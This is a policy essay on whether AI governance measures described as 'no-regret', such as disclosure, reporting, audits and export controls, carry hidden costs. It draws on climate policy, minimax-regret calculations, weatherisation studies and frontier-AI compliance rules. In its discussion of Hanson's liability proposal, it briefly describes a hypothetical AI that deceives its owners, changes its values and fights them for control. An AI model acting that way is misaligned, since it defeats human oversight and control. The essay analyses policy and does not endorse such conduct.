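# Hidden costs of supposedly no-regret AI safety measures

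## What "no-regret" means and which AI measures are given the name

A no-regret measure leaves society no worse off than doing nothing would in every credible future, including those in which the feared risk never appears. Researchers and think tanks apply this label, or a weaker version of it, to several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI): rules that make developers publish their safety practices, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical staff in government. They recommend these measures to everyone, regardless of beliefs about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

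The label is attractive because people who disagree about what AI is must share one set of laws. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) sorts opinion into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks today's AI is overhyped and worries about fraud, wasted capital and systems that do not work. The "normal technology" camp compares AI to electricity and sees it as powerful but slow to spread and manageable by ordinary institutions. The "autonomous power" camp expects systems that far exceed human abilities, perhaps within years, and fears that humans will lose control of them. Besides attaching different probabilities to the same events, the camps disagree about whether an AI system can itself be an actor, which historical comparisons apply, and whether test scores or the record of real deployments should count as evidence. A few more years of data may therefore not lead them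 to agree.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who named the middle camp, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that the usual ways of handling such a disagreement fail here. They argue that no compromise would serve both camps. Confining powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate markets and power, which is what they fear most if AI is normal. Spreading AI widely would have the opposite effects. They also don't think policymakers can weigh the outcomes by their probabilities, because AI catastrophe has no class of similar past events and no precise model from which to derive a number, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable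 people can reject. They therefore prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong.

Writers on AI use three terms for such policies, often interchangeably, although they make different claims. "No-regret" is the strictest, because a single credible future in which the measure does net harm is enough to refute it. A low-regret measure has a real but limited loss if the risk proves small, so anyone using the term has to say how large the loss is and who bears it. A robust policy performs acceptably across a wide range of assumptions, though it may not be the best option under any of them, and it can lose a fair amount in one future and still count as robust. Robustness in this sense comes from decision making under deep uncertainty, which *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* describes as a set of concepts and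 methods for decisions where knowledge is severely limited. Decision theorists also use "regret" in a technical sense, to mean the gap in a given future between the result of the option chosen and the result of the best one available. By that standard, a measure that beats inaction still carries regret if another option would have done better.

### The phrase in climate policy

The term "no regrets" was used in climate policy long before it was applied to AI. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that most countries had significant "no regrets" opportunities. Its *Third Assessment Report* (2001) defined them as options for cutting greenhouse-gas emissions whose net cost is negative. By convention, this net cost does not count avoided climate damage as a benefit. For example, insulating a draughty house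 saves the owner money on heating whether or not the planet warms. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) also points to the gains for farming and ecosystems when a climate policy cuts air pollution as well, gains that would arrive even if warming did less harm than projected.

The argument works because the accounting convention leaves the disputed quantity out of the calculation, so even a climate sceptic can check the savings on a heating bill.

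By the same convention, an AI safety measure would be no-regret only if its benefits covered its cost without counting any catastrophes it averted. Some measures might qualify, such as a better early-warning system for pathogens, which would also be useful against natural outbreaks. But a rule that makes a developer describe its precautions against the misuse of its models for weapons has no obvious benefit comparable to a lower heating bill. Supporters of AI measures therefore tend to make the weaker argument that the cost is too small to matter. That may well be true of a particular rule, but it is a low-regret claim, and much of the dispute about hidden costs comes from presenting it as a no-regret one.

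Even climate researchers had trouble defining and measuring no-regrets policies. In 2001 the IPCC mentioned a broader definition, under which a no-regrets policy would also, in hindsight, not have prevented even better outcomes, for instance through lock-in (the difficulty of changing or removing a rule or institution once it exists). It noted that the literature on cutting emissions had not adopted this definition, and that costing studies had used the no-regrets concept in different ways. In 2007 the IPCC judged that side benefits might in some cases match the cost of cutting emissions, but warned that the estimates were difficult to make and varied widely. These estimates covered things like health and energy use, which are much easier to measure than the effects of an AI disclosure rule. The IPCC had also said in 1995 that the risk of damage, aversion to risk and the precautionary principle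 all gave policymakers reasons to go beyond no-regrets measures.

### An early version for AI

The economist Robin Hanson made the case for this kind of AI policy in *Foom Liability*, a blog essay he last added a note to in June 2024. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario where an AI system improves itself very quickly, its values change along the way, and its owners don't notice until it can resist them. Hanson worries about this less than many people do, but he did not want policy to depend on his estimate of the risk or anyone else's. He asked for policies that bring big benefits if the risk is high and impose low costs if it is low.

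His candidate was a liability rule. The foom scenario is so specific, Hanson reasoned, that for every full disaster there should be many near misses, such as a system that tries to deceive its owners and fails. If owners must pay heavily for near misses, they will take care to avoid the disaster too. He proposed strict liability, under which the owner pays even if nobody can prove carelessness, with damages of

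D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm that victims suffered, M is a fixed positive amount, F is a multiplier greater than 1, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are self-improvement, agency, a wide scope of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, a great change of values, a fight with the owner for control, and theft of other people's property. If lawmakers set F at 2, harm that involved three of the signs would cost the owner eight times as much as the same harm with none.

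Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the foom scenario, replied that he could see the regime helping if it were enforced worldwide, so the proposal had some appeal on both sides of the debate. It would cost almost nothing in a calm future, because owners whose systems cause no such harm pay no damages. But Hanson would also require anyone at substantial risk of liability to carry insurance, and they would pay premiums even in a calm future. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that liability can deter the development of technology and that causation is often uncertain. The rule is low-regret at best, and the amount of regret depends on the values of M and F, which Hanson left open.

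### What the current proposals claim

Narayanan and Kapoor use the strict term "no regret" for three groups of policies. The first protects democratic institutions such as a free press. The second builds the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, and expertise in government. The third consists of direct safeguards, including early-warning systems, reports of adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. They call transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk, but in the same passage they say policymakers must balance the interests of industry against those of outsiders, which concedes that transparency has disadvantages for someone. They keep promoting competition and open models off the no-regret list because those steps could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they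 still recommend them, with caution.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The latter three had co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon surpass people. They gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, only faster and more cheaply, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. Yet all five would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to be open about their safety measures. They also want independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training, stronger whistleblower protection, and safe harbours, which shield independent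 safety researchers from legal action. They describe many such actions as "sensible in any possible future world".

The agreement behind that phrase is evidence of what well-informed opponents believe, not of what the measures would do. The Asterisk text doesn't specify which companies a rule would cover, how much detail it would require, or what compliance would cost, and critics of AI laws concentrate on those points. Agreement between two camps is also not a consensus, since nobody signed for the "mirage" view or for libertarians such as Adam Thierer, who want government to enforce existing law and encourage voluntary standards. The Federation of American Scientists also thinks several camps could support better testing, more transparency and more capable agencies, each for its own reasons, but adds that the camps "obviously do not imply identical policies".

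The boldest claim about cost is in *Radical Optionality*, by the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), which says its proposed measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. The paper proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate well later. It argues from four premises: AI may bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years; nobody knows what form that change will take; a technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight; and the capacity for oversight takes years to build. The proposed measures are transparency rules (duties to publish), reporting rules (duties to inform a government body, usually in confidence), audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security against theft, and hiring.

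Winter and Bullock's best example is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The companies did not oppose the basic idea when the department consulted them, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports. But sending the email is surely the smallest part of the work, because someone has to compile its contents, including safety test results and a description of the security around the model. The rule would add little burden for a company that already does this work, but more than the email suggests for one that has to do extra work or do it differently. Winter and Bullock concede that publication can expose trade secrets, that audits are more burdensome than reports, that whistleblower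 laws lead to some frivolous lawsuits, and that badly written reporting rules could harm innovation. They trust careful drafting and oversight by elected officials to limit these problems.

The larger cost of their plan is public spending. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, and argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is still worth the money if it has a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history. They accept that most of the programme would be redundant if AI progress stalls. Taxpayers would then have lost whatever it cost. So the plan may cost companies almost nothing and still not be no-regret for society. The case for it rests on expected value, a kind of reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, and will persuade only people who accept its first premise.

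The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, makes a milder claim and at least sets out a procedure for testing it. Its *AI Preparedness* offers Europe twenty policy options that are meant to do well in five futures: a plateau in AI progress, dominance by a few firms, an arms race between the United States and China, international diplomacy after a serious incident, and a takeoff in which AI automates its own development. Seven staff members scored more than forty options for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, judged how each would fare in every future, and voted for their top ten. They flagged an option if three or more of them saw significant risks in particular futures or thought its value depended heavily on which future arrived. Half of the final options, such as unified capital markets, are not specific to AI.

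CFG acknowledges that these are expert judgements rather than calculations, and that the method ignores how options affect one another. All seven scorers also work for CFG, which recommends the result. More important for the question of regret, the scheme does not score cost separately and counts money only as one component of difficulty. The published notes mostly cover how much an option would help in each future. For example, systems for verifying international AI agreements are rated essential in an arms race and less urgent in a plateau. Such ratings support calling an option robust, but they do not show that Europe would be glad to have paid for it.

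In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published the longest list, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. In it, Fist, Khan and colleagues discuss the use of AI to automate AI research. They are not sure that slowing such research would do more good than harm, partly because government might carry it out badly, so they look for preparations that meet five criteria. A measure should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. It should not create a regulatory system that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few firms.

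The third criterion is the low-regret test, which even an expensive measure can pass if its other benefits are clear. Several of the 23 recommendations resemble the climate model in this way. Faster permits for power lines, for example, would please people who have no fear of AI. Others call for modest public spending, such as at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. On disclosure, Fist and colleagues ask companies to share the science of AI progress voluntarily, and want legal duties only for risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that state how a model should behave.

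But the list of low-regret measures also includes export controls. Fist and colleagues want tighter limits on the sale of chip-making equipment to China. They also want to close the gaps that give Chinese companies access to advanced American chips, including approved sales, smuggling and rented cloud computing. They estimate that US companies now have about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies, and that stricter controls could raise that to well over a hundred times. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, class export controls as "nonproliferation", which they tell policymakers to reject because it is unenforceable and likely to reduce resilience.

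Another cost is the sellers' lost revenue. Fist and colleagues argue that chips are scarce, so every chip that goes to China is one that an American organisation cannot use. That is a reasonable reply while the shortage lasts. It is weakest if AI disappoints and demand falls, because blocked sales would then be lost rather than redirected to American buyers, and a low-regret measure is supposed to be worthwhile even in that case.

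Export controls are unusual in that their costs are already the subject of open dispute. For the measures that sound cheaper, critics name these:

- Compliance work weighs more heavily on small firms, and so can entrench large ones by giving them a lasting gain in market position.
- Developers may hold back open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.
- Academics and independent researchers may give up lawful work for fear of legal or commercial consequences, a chilling effect.
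- Know-your-customer rules, which make providers verify the identity of people who buy computing power or model access, reduce privacy.
- Identity checks shut out some legitimate users and drive others to providers that the rules do not reach.
- Safety disclosures may spread true information that helps attackers, an information hazard.
- Companies can present commitments as progress on safety when they reduce risk little or not at all, a practice known as safety-washing.
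- Cheap first steps may lead to costly later ones that are hard to undo.

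## How to test a claim of no regret

Calling a measure "no-regret" can mean that it never leaves society worse off than doing nothing, or that it is the best available option in every credible future. The word "regret" suggests the second, stronger claim, but policy writers who use the label usually defend only the first.

Written as a formula, regret in the decision theorists' sense is

R(a, s) = max_b V(b, s) − V(a, s)

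where V(a, s) is the net benefit of option a in future s, and the first term is the highest net benefit that any option on the list achieves there. An option that satisfies the stronger claim has zero regret in every future. Few options do, and the minimax regret rule, which goes back to work by Leonard Savage in 1951, is a way to choose among the rest. Find the largest regret of each option across all futures, then pick the option for which that figure is smallest.

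### A worked example

Suppose a government has three options and considers two futures, one where AI poses a severe risk and one where the risk is mild. The figures below are invented and are in arbitrary units of net benefit to society, with inaction set at zero.

| Option | Net benefit, severe risk | Net benefit, mild risk | Regret, severe risk | Regret, mild risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
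| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Disclosure rule | +30 | −2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Licensing of developers | +50 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The disclosure rule has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the minimax choice. But it is not a no-regret measure, even in the weaker sense, because if the risk is mild, it leaves society 2 units worse off than inaction would.

Whether the rule is worth having therefore depends on how likely the severe future is. If p is its probability, the rule beats inaction on average when

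30p − 2(1 − p) > 0

which means p must be above 2/32, or 6.25%. Licensing overtakes the disclosure rule only when p is above about 66%. Between those limits the disclosure rule is the best of the three on average, and people who disagree widely about the risk can all support it. Advocates of low-regret measures have this kind of agreement in mind.

Now suppose the disclosure rule has a hidden cost of 10 units in both futures, so that its true net benefits are +20 and −12. It then beats inaction only when p is above 37.5%, and licensing beats it when p is above about 48%. The range of p over which the rule is the best option has shrunk from sixty percentage points to about eleven, so the choice again depends on the probability that people were originally arguing about. The minimax ranking does not reflect this change, because the rule's largest regret has risen only to 30, still below the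 40 for licensing.

A hidden cost above 20 also changes the minimax choice from the disclosure rule to licensing, which few critics of the rule would welcome. At a cost of 25, the rule yields only 5 units in the severe future, 45 fewer than licensing, so licensing has the smallest maximum regret. This assumes that licensing does not carry the same hidden cost. If licensed companies would have to make the same disclosures, the cost should be subtracted from both options, and once it exceeds 24 the minimax choice is to do nothing. A critic who finds a hidden cost in one measure therefore has to say which alternatives share it.

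### Where costs escape the count

An estimate can leave out costs or overstate benefits in several ways. An analyst may count the hours a developer spends on a rule but leave out its effects on customers, rivals or researchers. The analysis may stop too early, before a temporary duty becomes permanent or a small office grows. The baseline may make the measure look better than it is. If a developer already runs safety tests, for instance, a law requiring them costs it little but also adds little, and an advocate can't claim both the low cost and the full benefit. Finally, the benefits may come from a model of how the measure should work instead of a record of how it has worked.

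All of these problems come up in the dispute over home insulation, a standard example of a no-regrets climate measure. Since 1976, the US government's Weatherization Assistance Program has paid for insulation, new furnaces and draught-proofing in more than 7 million poor households. The programme covers only energy improvements that its audit software predicts will save at least a dollar for every dollar spent on labour and materials.

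Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, checked this against energy bills in Michigan. They could not refuse anyone a federal benefit, so they randomised the encouragement to apply for it. They randomly chose a quarter of about 30,000 households that probably qualified, and a canvassing firm visited or telephoned most of these and helped with the paperwork. About 6% of the encouraged group had their homes weatherised, against less than 1% of the others. Since only chance separated the groups, they could attribute any difference in average energy use to the extra 5% of homes weatherised. Dividing that difference by the difference in participation gives the saving per weatherised home.

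Energy use in those homes fell by about 20%. The audit software had predicted savings of 56 million British thermal units a year per home, but actual savings were 17 million. Over the life of the improvements, the predicted savings were worth $9,810 and the actual savings $2,349, while the work cost $4,585. The dollar figures exaggerate the error somewhat, because the software discounted future savings at 3% a year and the central estimate of actual savings uses 6%. At 3%, the actual savings are worth $2,920, still less than the cost of the work. The 20% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, but a separate comparison between weatherised homes and applicants who had not received the work found savings of only 8 to 10%.

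People may have turned up the heating once it became cheaper, taking part of the benefit as comfort, but surveyors who measured indoor temperatures in 688 homes found no significant difference. Fowlie and colleagues think the most likely cause is the software, which overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25% and therefore projected savings that were too high.

They also found a cost to third parties. Part of what a household pays for gas and electricity covers the fixed cost of pipes and wires, so when one household uses less, the utility recovers that money from its other customers. A household that paid for the work itself would get a return of −2.3% a year. Adding the value of avoided emissions raises this to about zero. Excluding savings that only shift costs to other customers lowers it to −7.8%. None of these figures includes the considerable time that applicants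 spent on paperwork. Canvassing alone cost more than $1,000 for each home weatherised, although the households were being offered thousands of dollars of free work.

Supporters of the programme had already replied to Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015), an earlier version of the study that put the return at −9.5%. *Residential energy efficiency works* (2015), from the American energy-efficiency advocacy group ACEEE, fairly complained that headlines had generalised from one programme in parts of one state to the whole field. In *Two weeks on, a "WAP-up" on that E2e weatherization study*, the environmental group NRDC pointed out that agencies use the audit software to rank improvements, not to measure savings. But the same software decides which improvements pass the programme's cost test, so the claim that they pay for themselves still depends on its projections.

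The US Department of Energy gave the fullest reply in *Getting It Right* (2015). It argued that there was less to save in the Michigan homes because they were mostly heated by gas and unusually cheap to run, at $1,175 a year against $1,863 in a national sample of weatherised houses. The costs in the study also included safety work, such as asbestos removal, that isn't meant to lower heating bills. The study also covered a period of stimulus spending, when the programme had expanded many times over and its costs had risen. The department cited evaluations by Oak Ridge National Laboratory that put the benefits in ordinary years at 1.4 times the cost for energy savings alone, and at about 4 times with health and safety included.

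These figures are much better than Michigan's, but they still show that the measure was not reliably no-regret. For the stimulus years, the department itself put the ratio for energy savings at just below 1. The ratio of 4 depends on health benefits. A no-regrets calculation can include those, since by convention it leaves out only avoided climate damage, but they are hard to measure. Fowlie and colleagues objected that nearly $5,000 of the claimed benefit per home came from a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too hot or too cold. The evaluators had used a series of assumptions to turn the answers into deaths avoided. They had also left out the harm to health from higher indoor levels of radon and formaldehyde, which another study had measured in weatherised homes. That harm can take years to appear, so an evaluation that covers a few winters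 can easily miss it.

Later work in Illinois suggests that the Michigan result was not a fluke. Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, used data from the state's weatherisation programme to split the gap between projected and actual savings into its causes. Errors in the engineering models accounted for up to 41% of the gap, mainly because they overestimated the effect of wall insulation. Differences in the quality of the crews' work accounted for 43%, and changes in household behaviour for only 6%. More accurate engineering models would therefore have closed less than half of the gap.

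No instrument measures the effect of AI disclosure rules the way a gas meter measures gas use, so an error as large as Michigan's could go unnoticed for a long time. If the disclosure rule in the worked example delivered a third of its expected benefit in the severe future, 10 units instead of 30, the probability of that future needed to justify the rule would rise from 6.25% to almost 17%, even with no hidden cost. The rule's largest regret would double to 40, the same as licensing's.

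### Choosing by worst regret

A government might accept that no measure on its list is strictly no-regret and instead choose the one with the smallest maximum regret. This rule needs no probabilities, so it suits anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Maximin, an older rule that also needs no probabilities, picks the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Tokson (2024) uses it in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* to argue that governments should pass precautionary laws when a new technology carries a real but unquantified chance of catastrophe. If we apply maximin to the table above, it favours doing nothing, whose worst result is 0, against −2 for disclosure and −40 for licensing. This happens because the table measures everything relative to inaction, and so leaves out the damage from the catastrophe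 itself. If we put that damage at 100 units, the outcomes in the severe future become −100 for inaction, −70 for disclosure and −50 for licensing. Maximin then favours licensing, and the size of licensing's loss in the mild future doesn't matter as long as it is no more than 50. The regrets stay the same, because the 100 units come off every option in the severe future equally. Minimax regret is the better rule for a government that wants to avoid both overreacting and underreacting, since it counts the losses from unnecessary caution as well as those from disaster.

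But ignoring probabilities can lead to choices that are hard to defend. If the disclosure rule had a hidden cost of 15, its net benefits would be +15 and −17. Its largest regret would be 35, still the smallest of the three, so it would remain the minimax choice. Yet no estimate of the risk would justify choosing it. If the chance of severe risk is below about 44%, having no policy at all does better on average, and if the chance is higher, licensing does better.

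A rough estimate would often be enough to avoid this. In the example, someone who is sure only that the chance is between 10% and 30% should accept the disclosure rule at its original cost and reject it if it has a hidden cost of 10. Tokson thinks such estimates are possible. He would break an AI extinction scenario into steps, such as the development of AI that exceeds human abilities, its goals diverging from ours, and the loss of a species to a more capable one. Each step has precedents that help in estimating its probability, and the probabilities can be multiplied to get an overall figure. The precedents are loose, especially the one from invasive species, and people who doubt the whole scenario will doubt the figure. The estimate should therefore be a wide range, but a 1% chance should still be treated differently from a 90% chance.

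The minimax regret choice also depends on which options are compared. Suppose we add a worldwide moratorium to the worked example, in its original form, with net benefits of +120 if the risk is severe and −100 if it is mild. The best result in the severe future is now 120, so the largest regret rises to 90 for the disclosure rule and 70 for licensing. The moratorium's largest regret is 100. Licensing becomes the minimax choice, although neither licensing nor disclosure has changed and nobody will adopt the moratorium. An advocate can therefore change the result by adding an extreme option or leaving one out.

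*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the rule directly to AI, using an economic model in which a laboratory divides its computing power among research that makes AI more capable, research that makes it safer, and services for customers. Without regulation, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. A regulator wants to move computing power into safety research, but must fix the shares before anyone knows how well that research works.

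Gan considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is weak; in some, its lessons carry over badly to stronger models; and in three, safety research also speeds up the development of more capable AI. For each possibility, he finds how a fully informed regulator would divide computing power, subject to two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no milestone in AI progress may arrive more than 12 months late. A rule's regret is the chance of catastrophe under that rule minus the chance under the informed regulator's choice.

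In the main case, where customers can use all the computing power that research frees at the end of the period, the rule with the smallest maximum regret keeps capability research at 50% and raises safety research to 14.5% by taking from the customers' share. Its largest regret is 5.9 percentage points, all of it from not knowing whether safety research also speeds up capabilities. If safety research doesn't, the rule has no regret by Gan's count. Learning in advance whether safety research speeds up capabilities would eliminate the largest regret, but learning whether safety research is weak would not change it. A government can use a regret calculation to find which unknown is worth paying to resolve, and this may be the calculation's most practical use.

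A rule can have low regret in this model and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. In one of the 13 cases, where danger continues after the takeoff period, the chosen rule has zero regret because no other rule on the list would have done better, yet the chance of catastrophe is 99.25%.

The list is also narrow, as Gan acknowledges. It contains only rules that keep the safety share constant, in steps of half a percentage point. Elsewhere in the paper, he allows the share to start high and fall over time, within the same limit on lost services. When the regulator knows how safety research works, a falling share lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%, compared with 58% under the constant rule. So a rule with zero regret against the others on the list would have a regret of about seven percentage points if the list included rules that change over time.

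The result of a no-regret test depends as much on which futures it includes as on which options it compares. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly chance of catastrophe and a limit on delay. He counts the promise as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of safety-research productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. In his scenario, no policy can meet both limits if productivity is below 57% of the assumed value, so the regulator can guarantee them only with evidence that productivity is not that low. Likewise, anyone who claims that a measure would cause no regret in any credible future needs a reason for excluding the futures in which it fails.

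Gan's 13 possibilities leave out the one that matters most to sceptics, which is that AI isn't very dangerous. In all 13, the chance of catastrophe is between 51% and almost 100% if nobody changes course. The calculation limits lost services but doesn't count them as regret, so the minimax result doesn't show whether society would be glad of the policy if the risk turned out to be small. Gan does vary the danger when the regulator knows how safety research works. If the chance of catastrophe without regulation is 75%, the best constant shift of computing power from customers to safety lowers it by about 17 percentage points. If the chance is 5%, the same shift lowers it by about two points, and customers give up just as much.

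## What compliance with frontier AI rules costs

Developers pay to comply with a transparency or reporting rule whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, so any claim that such rules are low-regret depends first on the price of obeying them. The compliance burden is whatever a company spends or gives up because of a rule, beyond what it would have spent anyway. For a year in which a developer releases m models and has k incidents to report, it is roughly

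C = F + am + bk + D + U

*F* is the fixed cost of being subject to the rule, including lawyers to read it, staff to write a safety framework, and a whistleblower channel. The developer also pays an amount *a* for each model, mostly for tests and the report on them, and an amount *b* for each incident. *D* is the income it loses when a rule delays a release. *U* is the cost of legal uncertainty, such as advice on whether a law applies, or preparation for a law that a court may later strike down. Official estimates usually count only paperwork, so they leave out *D* and *U*, which can be larger than the paperwork costs.

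### What the rules require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and the European Union has a Code of Practice that explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with its AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and European rules for staff at AI laboratories. California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computational operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same two thresholds. The EU's safety duties apply to models deployed in the EU and start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

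| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025 for signatories; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
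| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | External evaluation of most new frontier models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A large developer in California must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with outside evaluators and protects its model's trained parameters from theft. It can be fined if it doesn't follow the framework. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report on its risk assessments. Developers who meet only the computing threshold can publish a simpler report, according to a California Legislature summary. Every three months, a large developer also sends the state's Office of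 Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's law has similar duties and also requires large developers to register with the state, renew their registration at least every two years, and pay assessments. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17.

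Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The auditor must have proven competence in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must get everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference between the three state laws.

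The EU Code requires more follow-up after an incident. A signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem, then a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta has not, but Kodama and Chen note that a company outside the Code must still show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, and may face more requests for information.

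### One email or 5,000 hours

The best official estimate of a developer's paperwork is for a reporting rule that never took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the rule in the Federal Register (2024), and Winter and Bullock describe it as requiring little more than an occasional email.

The email was only the first step. Each quarter, a company would have notified the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planning for the next six months, and of any very large computing cluster that it acquired or built. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's training activities, its physical and digital security, who held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete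 answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. Once it had nothing new to report, it could have confirmed this each quarter and stopped after seven confirmations.

The bureau estimated that all of this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That is about 333 hours each if there are 15 companies, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time, and 1,000 hours each, about half a working year, if there are five, as Winter and Bullock assume. The 5,000 hours are a forecast, because the bureau did not report how long companies had spent on the mandatory survey it sent them in January 2024.

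CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, told the bureau that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. It gave no figure of its own, and it had an interest in a lighter rule. But it supported the aim of the reporting and mostly wanted a slower, more predictable schedule, with reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions.

At an assumed $200 an hour for specialist time, the official estimate comes to $1 million a year for the whole industry, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies. If the true burden were ten times higher, each company would pay about $670,000, which is 0.13% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer under the state laws. So "one email" is a poor description of the rule, but Winter and Bullock are probably right that a large developer would hardly notice the expense.

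The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so nobody could compare the forecast with a year of actual reporting. Some conservatives had also objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence.

### Official figures for the laws that passed

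California's fiscal analysis of SB 53 estimated public spending but not what developers would spend. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. In 2026 the department asked for $4.3 million in one-time and continuing funds to carry out its new duties, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

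The committee was also looking at a stricter bill than the one that became law. The July 2025 draft required yearly audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators later dropped the audits. According to a California Legislature analysis, the amendments also cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. These changes support Winter and Bullock's claim that careful drafting can keep the burden down. Complaints about the cost of early drafts may therefore not apply to the law as passed.

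Illinois will charge large developers their pro rata share of what its agency spends on administering the law. If that were the same $2 million a year that California's Justice Department expected, and five companies split it equally, each would pay $400,000, about six times the assumed price of 333 hours of reporting. The fee wouldn't add to the total cost to society, because it only moves the cost of the agency's staff from taxpayers to developers.

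The EU has debated costs for longer, but mostly the costs of other duties. In 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, claimed in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He took his cost figures from a study for the European Commission. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had worked on that study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems, a small share of all AI, and that the highest cost figure assumed a company had none of the required practices in place. These objections are fair, and any cost estimate for the state laws also depends on how many companies are counted and what they were already doing. But the 2021 proposal had no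 special rules for general-purpose models, so neither side's numbers can be used for the Code of Practice.

No developer appears to have published what it has spent on complying with SB 53 or the Code, and nobody seems to have measured it independently. The Illinois audits have no price yet because the duty doesn't begin until 2028. An auditor with full access to unredacted documents and expertise in frontier models may well cost more than all the reporting. Winter and Bullock call the burden of a well-designed audit "fairly minimal" and say that some leading AI companies have asked for auditing requirements. This suggests that those companies expect the cost to be bearable, but it doesn't show how large the cost would be.

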